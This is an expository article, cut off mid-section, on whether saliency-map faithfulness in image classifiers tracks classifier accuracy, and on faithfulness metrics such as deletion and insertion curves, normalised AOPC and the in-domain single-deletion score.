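# Whether Explanation Faithfulness for Image Classifiers Tracks Model Competence, and How to Measure Faithfulness Without Ground Truth

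## What faithfulness and competence mean for an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as breeds of dog, kinds of skin lesion, or real and synthetic photographs. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with constants learned from labelled examples. Anyone with labelled pictures can check how often such a network is right. Finding out why it gave a particular answer is much harder, because the answer comes from millions of multiplications that don't correspond to anything a person would recognise as a reason.

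An attribution map, or saliency map, is one attempt to explain a classifier's output. It scores each pixel or region by how much it contributed to that output, and software usually displays the scores as a heat map over the image. The map is faithful to the extent that the scores match what the output depended on. People consult these maps when deciding whether to believe a diagnosis or a finding of forgery, so it matters whether the maps are equally faithful everywhere or mostly where the classifier performs well.

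### From a picture to a score

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe the standard design. A colour image goes through a series of layers. Each layer slides a set of learned filters over the output of the layer before, sets negative responses to zero (the ReLU operation) and often keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. The last layers combine what remains into one raw number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

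p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C))

The probabilities sum to one, so the probability of "dog" can fall just because the logit for "wolf" went up. Softmax also flattens differences near the top. With two classes, raising the logit lead from 6 to 10 raises the probability only from 0.9975 to 0.99995. A map can explain either the logit or the probability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines attribution on the logit, while *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines it on an output between 0 and 1.

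Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution for a network F, an input x of n values, and a baseline x′, which is an image that represents the absence of information (typically a black one). The attribution is a list of n numbers, where the i-th number is the contribution of x_i to F(x) relative to the baseline. The baseline is necessary because a pixel's contribution can only be judged against what would have been in its place.

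### Three families of methods

Gradient methods start from the rate at which the output changes when a pixel changes a little. Used directly, that rate fails wherever the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a one-input network, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the only input there is gets no credit. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the image:

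a_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the toy network, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over half of the line and 0 over the other half, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in output. The attributions always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property the paper calls completeness.

Class activation maps work deeper inside the network. The last convolutional layer represents the image as a coarse grid, and each of its feature maps records how strongly one learned feature responded in each cell. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes the gradient of one class's logit with respect to every cell of a feature map and averages it over the cells to get that map's weight. It then sums the weighted maps and applies a ReLU, which sets negative cells to zero. On VGG-16, a widely used network, the result is a 14 × 14 grid, which software stretches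 over the photograph.

The Grad-CAM paper justifies the final ReLU on the grounds that negative cells probably belong to other classes, and that without it the maps sometimes spread beyond the object and located it less well. Both reasons concern finding objects, but a region that lowered the score also affected the output, and a Grad-CAM map leaves it blank.

Perturbation methods need no access to the inside of the network. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, a technique known as occlusion. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, covering the dog's face lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and "tennis ball" became the top label. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) hides many places at once. It multiplies the image by many random masks, runs the network on each result, and scores a pixel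 by the average output over the masks that left it visible.

Maps from different methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every method depends on an assumption about what counts as an absent feature or a nearby input, so a user can't resolve the disagreement by finding a neutral method.

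### Faithful is different from plausible

Suppose a classifier labels a picture of a dog in snow "wolf" because of the snow. A map that highlights the snow is faithful because it shows what the classifier relied on, even though it looks odd to a person. A map that highlights the dog is plausible, meaning it agrees with what a person would point to, but unfaithful.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) reports an experiment with such a classifier, which the researchers made bad on purpose. They trained it on 20 images in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it. After they also saw explanations that marked the snow, only 3 trusted it, and the number who named snow as a possible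 cue rose from 12 to 25. The sample is small, but the experiment is a clear example of a poor classifier with a useful explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, since a person who could tell whether a map was right would already understand the model and wouldn't need the map. The same objection applies to scoring maps by their overlap with a box around the object. In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, if a network classifies an image of a car on a road as "car" because of the road, a score based on the box penalises a map that correctly highlights the road.

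The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness matters for the question of competence because plausibility can rise with accuracy for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system for text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its explanations look better on correct answers and its users make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflects how the model reached its answer.

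Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 crowd workers maps from VGG-16 and from the older, less accurate AlexNet (mean average precision 79.09 against 69.20), using only images that both networks had classified correctly. When the maps came from a high-resolution variant of Grad-CAM, the workers rated VGG-16 more reliable by 1.27 on a scale from −2 to +2. So the more accurate network had the better-looking maps, but the workers had no evidence about whether those maps were also more faithful. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) report in *EvalAttAI* that networks built to withstand noise gave more convincing maps, but that these maps were not generally more faithful by the paper's measure.

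Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. They found that the Grad-CAM maps for the cat and the dog still highlighted the animals, and they count this as robustness. It might equally mean that the maps track the animals' locations more closely than the model's decision.

### Competence, and four ways in which it varies

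Competence is how well a classifier separates the classes on a given set of images. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of images that the classifier labels correctly. For two classes researchers often prefer the AUC, the probability that a random positive image (a fake, say) scores above a random negative one (a real photograph). An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Accuracy and AUC can come apart. A detector that gives every fake a score of 0.4 and every real photograph 0.1 has an AUC of 1, yet with a cut-off at 0.5 it misses every fake. (Papers on attribution, *RISE* among them, also write "AUC" for the area under a curve of falling probability, which is an unrelated quantity.)

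Since competence belongs to a classifier and a set of images together, a researcher who wants to see whether faithfulness goes along with it has several ways to make it vary:

- **Groups of images, one network.** A deepfake detector may catch nearly everything from one generator (a method that produces synthetic or manipulated images) and do no better than chance on another.
- **Stages of training.** The images stay the same and the researcher saves the network at intervals. Zeiler and Fergus saw the features in the upper layers develop only after 40 to 50 passes through the training data, so an early snapshot may depend on quite different things from the finished network.
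- **Different networks**, such as VGG-16 and AlexNet on the same photographs.
- **Right and wrong predictions of one network.** Petsiuk and colleagues show a picture of several sheep in which a network also detected a cow. Their map for "cow" landed on the one black sheep, which seems a perfectly good account of a mistake.

A correlation in one of these settings is little reason to expect one in another. Groups of images differ in texture and content as well as difficulty, and networks differ in architecture as well as accuracy. Texture, content or architecture could change a faithfulness score on its own.

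### Why there is no ground truth

Selvaraju and colleagues remark that a fully faithful explanation would arguably be the entire description of the model. That description would include all the weights and arithmetic, which nobody can read. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that an explanation of a black box cannot match it perfectly, because if it did, the model would have been interpretable in the first place.

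Grad-CAM summarizes the joint effect of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image with a map of 196 numbers. Even a map with one number per pixel cannot show that two regions matter only in combination. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit for the output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value everywhere along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer somewhat subjective. There is no single correct attribution here even though we know exactly what the function computes, which we do not for a large network.

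Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, conclude that faithfulness is a common but incompletely specified relation between a model and an explanation. They prove that three established criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In practice, researchers test faithfulness indirectly, most often by removing part of the input and observing the output. For text, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) likewise describes proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

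Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms instead of such tests because every test they could think of mixed up artefacts of altering the image, misbehaviour of the model and misbehaviour of the attribution method. This is a particular problem here because low competence more or less means a misbehaving model. A low faithfulness score on a weak classifier could come from the map or from the way the classifier reacts to the test.

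### Nothing in the definitions ties the two together

Accuracy compares a classifier's outputs with the labels. Faithfulness compares a map with the classifier, and the labels don't come into it.

Suppose a classifier answers "horse" whenever a certain watermark is in the corner of the picture and "car" otherwise. On photographs in which every car and no horse has the watermark, it is wrong every time, but a saliency map that puts all its weight on that corner is still a perfect account of every decision. Moving the watermarks from the cars to the horses raises accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent and leaves the map's faithfulness unchanged.

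*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) describes a similar classifier. It used Fisher vectors, an image-recognition technique older than deep networks, and had excellent test accuracy for horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag, and the heat maps for those pictures concentrated on the tag. The researchers checked the maps by editing images. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the "horse" output, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classification from "car" to "horse".

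Deep networks behave similarly. *Mark My Words* (2023) reports that in some networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, as many as 285 outputs are sensitive to Chinese watermarks. It also cites an average performance drop of 10.6% when such watermarks appear on the validation images.

It is even easier to pair an accurate classifier with an unfaithful explanation, because a map of random noise is unfaithful however accurate the network is. Published methods can fail in a similar way. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method, produced nearly identical maps for the cat and the dog in one picture, and such maps can hardly explain the difference between the two scores.

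Faithfulness and competence may still be linked in practice. Jacovi and Goldberg expect faithfulness to be a matter of degree that varies between models, tasks and regions of the input space, and it could well vary with competence too. The measurements so far conflict. A 2026 study of deepfake detectors reports a correlation of +0.94 between competence and faithfulness across 20 generators, while large studies across models found that faithfulness tends to fall as competence rises.

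## Removing regions in order of importance: deletion and insertion curves

If a map correctly identifies the parts of an image that a classifier relied on, destroying those parts first should lower the classifier's output faster than destroying parts the map ranks low. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder et al., 2015) turned this idea into a score, and many later faithfulness scores are variations on it.

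### The procedure

For one image and one map, the test runs as follows:

1. Divide the image into regions and rank them by attribution, highest first.
2. Run the classifier on the intact image and record its output for the class that the map explains.
3. Overwrite the top-ranked region with something uninformative, run the classifier again and record the output.
4. Overwrite the next region as well, without restoring the first, and continue to a chosen stopping point.
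5. Plot the outputs against the number of regions removed, and reduce the curve to one number.

Samek and colleagues use the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × ⟨ Σ_{k=0}^{L} [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ] ⟩

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the intact image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals, L is the number of removals, f is the output for the class, and the angle brackets stand for an average over images. Each term is the output lost so far, so AOPC is the average loss along the curve, and higher is better. If an image has three regions that contribute 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 to an output of 0.9, removing them from largest contribution to smallest gives outputs of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an AOPC of 0.425. The reverse order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and an AOPC of 0.275.

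Samek and colleagues overwrote squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random values, stopping after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections and included a random order of removal for comparison. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels, had the highest AOPC on all three collections. Maps made from plain gradients, also a published method, had a lower AOPC than the random order on one collection.

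### Deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The deletion score of Petsiuk and colleagues follows the same procedure, but sets pixels to zero until the whole image is removed. It is the area under the curve of class probability against the fraction of pixels removed. If the map is good, the probability drops sharply early on, so a lower score is better. If both scores use the same removal steps and the same model output, the deletion score is roughly the starting probability minus the AOPC.

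Their insertion score starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image, restores the original pixels with the most important first, and again takes the area under the probability curve. With a good map, the probability rises early, so a higher score is better.

Research on text classifiers has its own names for similar quantities. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of texts in which people have marked the supporting evidence, write r for the highlighted part of an input x and m for the probability of the predicted class:

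comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

For maps with graded scores, r is set in turn to the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, and the results are averaged. The averaged comprehensiveness is a coarse version of AOPC. Sufficiency is closer to insertion, since it measures how far the output falls below its value on the full input when only the top-ranked words are present.

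| Score | What happens to the input | What the score measures | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC | most important regions go first | mean drop in output | higher |
| Deletion | most important pixels go first | area under the probability curve | lower |
| Insertion | most important pixels return first | area under the probability curve | higher |
| Comprehensiveness | highlighted part goes | drop in probability | higher |
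| Sufficiency | only the highlighted part stays | drop in probability | lower |

Papers define deletion and insertion scores differently, so the name alone doesn't show whether a higher score is better. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) calculates its "deletion score" by removing the least important pixels first, so a higher area under the curve is better.

### What a curve can establish

As *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) explains, a deletion curve starts at the model's output for the original image and ends at its output for the fully replaced one. The map affects neither value, so two maps tested on the same model and image, with the same kind of replacement, produce curves with the same endpoints. Any difference in the area under the curves comes from the order in which the maps rank the regions. The method therefore supports the conclusion that one map orders the regions better than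 another for that model and image.

Deletion and insertion scores depend only on the order in which a map ranks regions, so a map that gives its top region 90% of the credit scores the same as one that gives it 30% if they rank every region alike. A half-erased photograph is also unlike anything in the training data, and this unfamiliarity can itself change the classifier's output.

Deletion and insertion can also give conflicting results for the same map. Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *POLY-CAM*, tested more than a dozen methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Integrated Gradients and a related gradient method did well on deletion and very poorly on insertion. Removing the pixels these methods rank highest damages the prediction, but those pixels alone aren't enough to support it. Englebert and colleagues combine the two tests by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion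 score, but they still regard looking at the maps as the gold standard.

### Why differences in confidence mislead

Comparing scores between models, or between groups of images on which one model's confidence differs, causes problems. Most of these scores use the softmax probability, which flattens near 0 and 1 (saturation). *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) gives the slope of a class's probability p with respect to its own logit as p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and approaches zero at either end.

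With two classes, the probability of a class depends only on the margin, which is its logit minus the other class's logit: p = 1/(1 + e^(−margin)). Suppose removing a region lowers the margin by 2 in each of two images.

| | Confident image | Uncertain image |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before and after | 7 → 5 | 0.4 → −1.6 |
| Probability before and after | 0.9991 → 0.9933 | 0.599 → 0.168 |
| Drop in margin | 2 | 2 |
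| Drop in probability | 0.006 | 0.431 |

The region carried the same amount of evidence in both images, but removing it lowers the probability about 75 times more in the image where the model was uncertain. If a map ranked this region first in both images, the ranking was equally correct in both.

Saturation does not always penalise confident predictions, so a researcher cannot assume which way the error runs. Suppose each image contains ten regions, and removing any one of them lowers the margin by 2. Every order of removal is then equally good, so no map can do better than any other. After four removals, the AOPC is 0.21 for the confident image and 0.44 for the uncertain one, but after all ten it is 0.64 and 0.53. The confident image loses little probability at first but has more to lose overall, so the stopping point determines which image appears to have the better explanation.

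Saturation bears directly on whether faithfulness tracks competence, because competent classifiers tend to be confident. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) attributes to saturation the result of an early deletion-curve analysis, which ranked deepfake detectors by competence in the opposite order to every other metric.

Published results on ordinary photographs show that such comparisons can be unstable. Petsiuk and colleagues tested four methods on VGG-16 and on the more accurate ResNet-50, and wrote that the values were better for ResNet-50, as expected from the better classifier. Their insertion scores support this (for RISE, 0.727 on ResNet-50 against 0.666 on VGG-16), but their deletion scores are higher, and therefore worse, on ResNet-50 for all four methods (0.108 against 0.098 for RISE).

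Englebert and colleagues found the same split with Grad-CAM. ResNet-50 did better than VGG-16 on insertion (0.65 against 0.58) and much worse on deletion (0.31 against 0.18). ResNet-50's probabilities may fall less when images are damaged, which would raise both curves regardless of the map. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score doesn't settle which network does better either. For Grad-CAM, the difference is larger for ResNet-50 in Petsiuk and colleagues' figures (0.55 against 0.51) but larger for VGG-16 in Englebert and colleagues' (0.40 against 0.35). The two teams replaced deleted pixels differently, among other differences in method.

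### Partial remedies and what they cost

**Using logits.** In the worked example the margin drops by 2 both times, so measuring on the logits removes the distortion. But logits have no common scale. Doubling every weight and bias in a network's last layer doubles its logits, and therefore a logit-based AOPC, without changing any predicted label. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, note more generally that changing only a model's calibration, meaning how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right, can alter the score. They conclude that deletion curves don't allow comparisons between models.

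Within a single network the logit scale is constant, but a logit-based score can still favour confident images. Assume that a blank image has a margin of zero and that ten regions share the evidence equally. The AOPC on the margin is then 3.5 for an image that starts at 7 and 0.2 for one that starts at 0.4, even though every ordering of the regions is again equally good. Dividing by the starting margin would give 0.5 for both, but this is unreliable when the starting margin is close to zero, as it is for many images under a weak classifier.

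**Dividing by the starting score.** Several measures express the drop in confidence relative to the initial confidence. The Average Drop, which the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes, is the percentage of confidence lost when the network is given only the highlighted part of the image. *Soft-CAM* (2025), on medical images, records relative drops as it covers the highest-ranked patches. Division gives all curves the same starting height, so a prediction that began at 0.6 can also lose 100%. It doesn't correct for how little softmax scores change near 1. In the worked example, the relative drops are 0.6% and 72%, so division widens the gap from about 75-fold to about 124-fold.

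In *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2023) noticed that a model's stability under pixel removal correlated with its confidence. They therefore tested each model on the 250 images it was most confident about, and also divided the curves by the initial mean confidence. Hesse and colleagues object that selecting images this way introduces bias, because those images may not represent the rest. Two models may also be tested on different images, since the 250 are selected separately for each model.

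Predictions with similarly high confidence can also have different margins. Margins of 10 and 20 both give a probability above 0.9999, but the prediction with the larger margin can lose twice as much evidence before its curve starts to fall.

A milder filter, used in *Soft-CAM* and *What Pixels Are Enough?*, keeps every correct prediction and drops the wrong ones, whose explanations may matter most to a user. This makes it awkward for studying competence. If a detector misses most of the fakes from one generator, its faithfulness score on that weakest group would come only from the few fakes it catches, which are probably the easiest.

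**Comparing with a random order.** DeYoung and colleagues report scores for random rankings as a reference point because the metrics depend on the underlying model. A random ranking is a trivial control, meaning a map made without using the model. Its sufficiency ranged from −0.026 on one of their seven datasets to 0.487 on another, and differences in explanation quality can't account for that spread. Subtracting the control's score gives all models a common zero but doesn't change the scale, so a curve compressed by saturation stays compressed.

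**Normalising by the best and worst possible orders.** Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that the softmax is not the only source of the difficulty. Their first example is a pair of linear models with four inputs, all set to 1. One model has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the other has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both output 1, and the correct attributions are the weights. With these attributions, the first model gets a comprehensiveness of 0.75 and the second 0.90, because the second relies mostly on one input and loses most of its output when that input is removed.

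Interactions between inputs also limit how high a ranking can score. If either of two inputs is enough for the model, removing just one changes nothing, and in their example no ranking can score above 0.6. If the model needs both, the highest possible score is 0.925.

Edin and colleagues therefore search for the orders that give the highest and lowest AOPC for each model and input, and rescale:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

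They tested this normalisation on twelve text classifiers. The average ceiling was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another on the same dataset, so a raw score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Normalising barely changed how attribution methods ranked within a model, with rank correlations between raw and normalised scores of 0.81 to 0.99. When models were ranked instead, the correlation fell as low as 0.25. This supports using deletion curves to choose between maps for one model but undermines using them to compare models, although the evidence comes from text, not images.

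An exact search has to try every order, which takes too much computing time for more than about a dozen regions. The approximate search keeps only the B most promising partial orders at each step and needs about B × N² model runs for N regions. On a 14 × 14 grid with B = 5, that is about 192,000 runs for a single image. One of the text datasets needed B = 1,000.

Some differences between models remained after the rescaling. With the best attribution method, one film-review classifier had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 and another had 0.44. Edin and colleagues suspect that the second model combines words in ways that the assumptions of current attribution methods rule out, but they have not tested this.

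## Removing one region at a time: rank correlation between importance and effect

Deletion curves are hard to compare between models because their height depends on the model's confidence and on how it combines regions. The single-deletion score avoids much of this dependence by removing one region at a time, always from the intact image, and using only the order of the resulting drops.

### The procedure

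1. Divide the image into P patches, usually squares in a grid, and add up the attribution inside each one.
2. Record the classifier's output on the intact image, as for a deletion curve.
3. Overwrite one patch, run the classifier again and record how far the output fell.
4. Restore that patch and do the same with the next, until every patch has had a turn.
5. Rank the patches by attribution and by drop, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

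The Spearman correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation applied to ranks instead of raw values. It is 1 when the rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If there are no ties, it equals

r = 1 − 6 Σd² / (P(P² − 1))

where d is the difference between a patch's two ranks. Here is an example with five patches:

| Patch | Attribution | Rank | Drop | Rank | d² |
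|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.20 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.7 | 2 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 3 | 0.10 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 0.2 | 4 | 0.01 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 0.1 | 5 | 0.03 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so r = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Dividing every drop by 100 doesn't change the ranks, so the score is still 0.8.

The map in this example swaps A with B and D with E. Each swap lowers the correlation by 0.1, although A and B strongly affect the classifier's output and D and E barely affect it. This equal weighting can give a useful map a low score. If only one of 16 patches has any real effect, a map that ranks it first and orders the other 15 at random scores about 0.18 on average.

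Hesse and colleagues report that Selvaraju and colleagues had used a similar test, comparing attribution scores with the probability drops from a sliding mask. An occlusion map made with the same patches, replacement and output would score exactly 1, because its values are those drops. The single-deletion score therefore measures how well a map agrees with occlusion.

### Why the score allows comparisons between models

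With two classes, the probability always rises when the margin rises. If removing patch A lowers the margin more than removing patch B does, it also lowers the probability more, even when saturation makes both drops in probability small.

The next table uses the same five attributions and multiplies the earlier margin drops by ten. One image starts at a margin of 7 and the other at 0.4.

| Patch | Drop in margin | Drop in probability, confident image | Drop in probability, uncertain image |
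|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.0058 | 0.431 |
| B | 3 | 0.0171 | 0.530 |
| C | 1 | 0.0016 | 0.244 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.024 |
| E | 0.3 | 0.0003 | 0.074 |
| Spearman correlation with the map | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Pearson correlation with the map | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The Pearson correlation is also unaffected by uniform rescaling, but saturation compresses some drops more than others, so the same map gets two quite different Pearson scores. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* relies on rank stability in its version of the score, which uses an 8 × 8 grid.

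Rounding is an exception. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a margin above about 17 gives a probability of exactly 1. Every patch whose removal leaves the margin above that level has a recorded drop of zero, so these patches tie.

With more than two classes, the choice between logit and probability can change the ranking. Suppose a classifier gives logits of 5 for "dog", 4 for "wolf" and 0 for "car". Removing the fur lowers both animal logits by 2, while removing the collar lowers only the "dog" logit, by 1. The fur matters more by the "dog" logit (a drop of 2 against 1). But the probability of "dog" falls from 0.73 to 0.71 without the fur and to 0.50 without the collar, so the collar matters far more by that measure. The measures disagree because the fur is evidence for either animal, while the collar is evidence for a dog rather than a wolf. Both rankings are valid, but a study has to report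 which output it used. The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), always gives the same ranking as the probability and doesn't saturate.

Another advantage is that the scale has the same reference points for every model. A random ranking scores 0 on average and a perfect one scores 1, whereas the best achievable AOPC varied widely between the text classifiers that Edin and colleagues tested. Scores for single images are still noisy. With 16 patches, a random ranking's score has a standard deviation of about 0.26, so only averages over many images are very informative.

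Hesse and colleagues argue that the score can improve only if the map ranks the patches better, so a change in calibration alone can't raise it. The main objection to comparing models with deletion curves therefore doesn't apply here. But the ranking task still isn't equally hard for every model, because when a model depends on one patch, the order of the other 15 is almost arbitrary.

### The in-domain single-deletion score

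Part of a drop may still come from the unfamiliar look of a damaged image. In 2024 Hesse and colleagues addressed this with the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS), which they compute after teaching the network to expect missing patches:

IDSDS = (1/N) Σₙ r( ⟨Aₙ(m)⟩, ⟨f(xₙ) − f(xₙ without patch m)⟩ )

Here N is the number of images, Aₙ(m) is the sum of the attributions in patch m of image n, f is the logit of the target class, the angle brackets list the values for all P patches, and r is the Spearman correlation. The standard version uses 16 patches and sets the removed patch to zero after the usual pixel normalisation.

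The researchers take a network already trained on ImageNet and train it for 30 more epochs, or passes through the data. Each time an image comes up, it has a 50% chance of missing one randomly chosen patch. Intact images and the 16 possible damaged versions therefore appear in the ratio 16 : 1 : 1 : … : 1. The test has the same ratio, because it compares each damaged version once with the intact image. For ResNet-50, the extra training took about seven hours.

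The random choice of patch prevents class information from leaking through the mask. If a test blanked out the pixels that a map had marked on a bird, the hole might be bird-shaped, and a network trained on such images could learn to recognise the hole. The mutual information between the class C and the mask M measures how much the mask gives away:

I(C; M) = H(M) − H(M | C)

H(M) is the uncertainty about the mask, and H(M | C) is the uncertainty that remains once the class is known. The random draw doesn't depend on the image or its label, so knowing the class doesn't help predict the mask. The two terms are therefore equal, and the mutual information is zero. The draw doesn't depend on the attribution method either, so one fine-tuned network can be used to test every method, whereas some retraining methods need a new network for each.

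To check the fine-tuning, Hesse and colleagues measured accuracy on intact images and on images without their "worst-case" patch, the one whose removal did the most damage.

| Network | Intact images, before → after | Worst-case patch missing, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.12% → 76.92% | 41.94% → 53.97% |
| VGG-16 | 71.59% → 72.07% | 36.39% → 46.31% |
| ViT-B/16 (a transformer) | 81.43% → 82.74% | 57.92% → 64.55% |
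| BagNet-33 | 64.21% → 68.37% | 47.36% → 55.21% |

They take the gains in the last column as a sign that the network has become familiar with missing patches, and attribute the remaining gap to the loss of important information. But the network may also have learned to rely on backup cues when a patch is missing, which would make it somewhat different from the original.

Their comparisons suggest that fine-tuning changes the network only slightly. The target-class probabilities differed by 0.049 on average between the original and fine-tuned ResNet-50, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. For Grad-CAM maps, the differences were 0.047 and 0.193. But an IDSDS value describes the fine-tuned network, so anyone auditing a network already in use must assume that the result carries over to it.

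### How 23 attribution methods ranked

Hesse and colleagues used the score to compare 23 methods on ImageNet. Two work only on transformers, and two others are networks designed to produce their own explanations. The table shows some results for ResNet-50, along with scores from two older tests (single deletion without the fine-tuning and a deletion-curve score). Higher is better in every column.

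| Method | IDSDS | Single deletion, no fine-tuning | Deletion curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, uniform baseline | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.198 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 | 0.537 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.208 | 0.162 |
| RISE | 0.131 | 0.192 | 0.480 |
| Plain gradients | 0.127 | 0.183 | 0.196 |
| Gradient times input | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.124 |

Grad-CAM clearly led on both older tests but fell behind one version of Integrated Gradients on IDSDS. Fine-tuning alone lowered Grad-CAM's score from 0.342 to 0.236. The overall rankings with and without fine-tuning were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.89, so single deletion on an unmodified network ranks methods reasonably well overall but less reliably among the highest scorers.

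All these scores are low. The self-explaining networks did better, with 0.314 for a B-cos version of ResNet-50 and 0.797 for BagNet-33. One would expect BagNet-33 to score high under single deletion, because it scores small windows of the image separately and averages the results, so the effect of removing one patch depends little on the rest of the image.

Discarding the sign of the attributions by taking their absolute values cut the rank correlation for the leading version of Integrated Gradients from 0.255 to 0.125. Removing a patch that counts against the class raises the output, so the patch should have a negative attribution. Taking the absolute value can move it to the top of the ranking. Deletion curves, by contrast, had favoured absolute values. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the sign matters more when the damaged image is close to the original, and the size matters more when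 most of the image is gone.

Maps computed on logits also scored higher than maps computed on probabilities for nearly every method. But the test measures drops in the logit, which weakens this result as evidence for using logits.

The ranking of methods was stable across settings. Filling the patch with random values or a blurred copy of the image gave rankings that correlated with the standard one at 0.99 and 0.96, and rankings from five training runs with different random seeds correlated at 0.996 or higher. The number of patches had more effect. Rankings with 4 and 16 patches correlated at 0.93, and those with 16 and 64 patches at 0.90. With 64 patches, as many as in the deepfake study's 8 × 8 grid, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to tell apart.

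These 2024 results are for ImageNet classifiers and don't cover methods published since. Across networks, the best IDSDS tended to fall as accuracy rose.

### Removing random groups: faithfulness correlation

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define a related score that removes several features (pixels or patches) at once:

faithfulness correlation = corr over S of ( Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ , f(x) − f(x with S replaced) )

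Here φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, S is a set of features of a fixed size, and corr is the Pearson correlation between the summed attribution and the drop across many randomly drawn sets. When each set contains one patch, this correlation is the single-deletion score computed on raw values instead of ranks.

Removing larger sets of features can show how they work together, but there are far too many sets to try them all. Sixteen patches contain 1,820 different groups of four, and the number is far larger for individual pixels. Bhatt and colleagues warn that an estimate from a sample of sets may therefore be inaccurate.

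Faithfulness correlation uses raw values, so saturation can distort it when it is computed on probabilities, as the Pearson figures of 0.67 and 0.91 above illustrate. Computing it on logits avoids this problem. *H-Sets* (2026), which proposes a new attribution method for image classifiers, uses logits and reports that its method outperforms all the others it tested on this measure.

### Predicting the size of the drop: infidelity

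A map can rank patches perfectly and still give the wrong amounts. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduces a measure that penalises such errors, which Shanklin and colleagues write as

infidelity = E_I [ ( Σᵢ φᵢIᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )² ]

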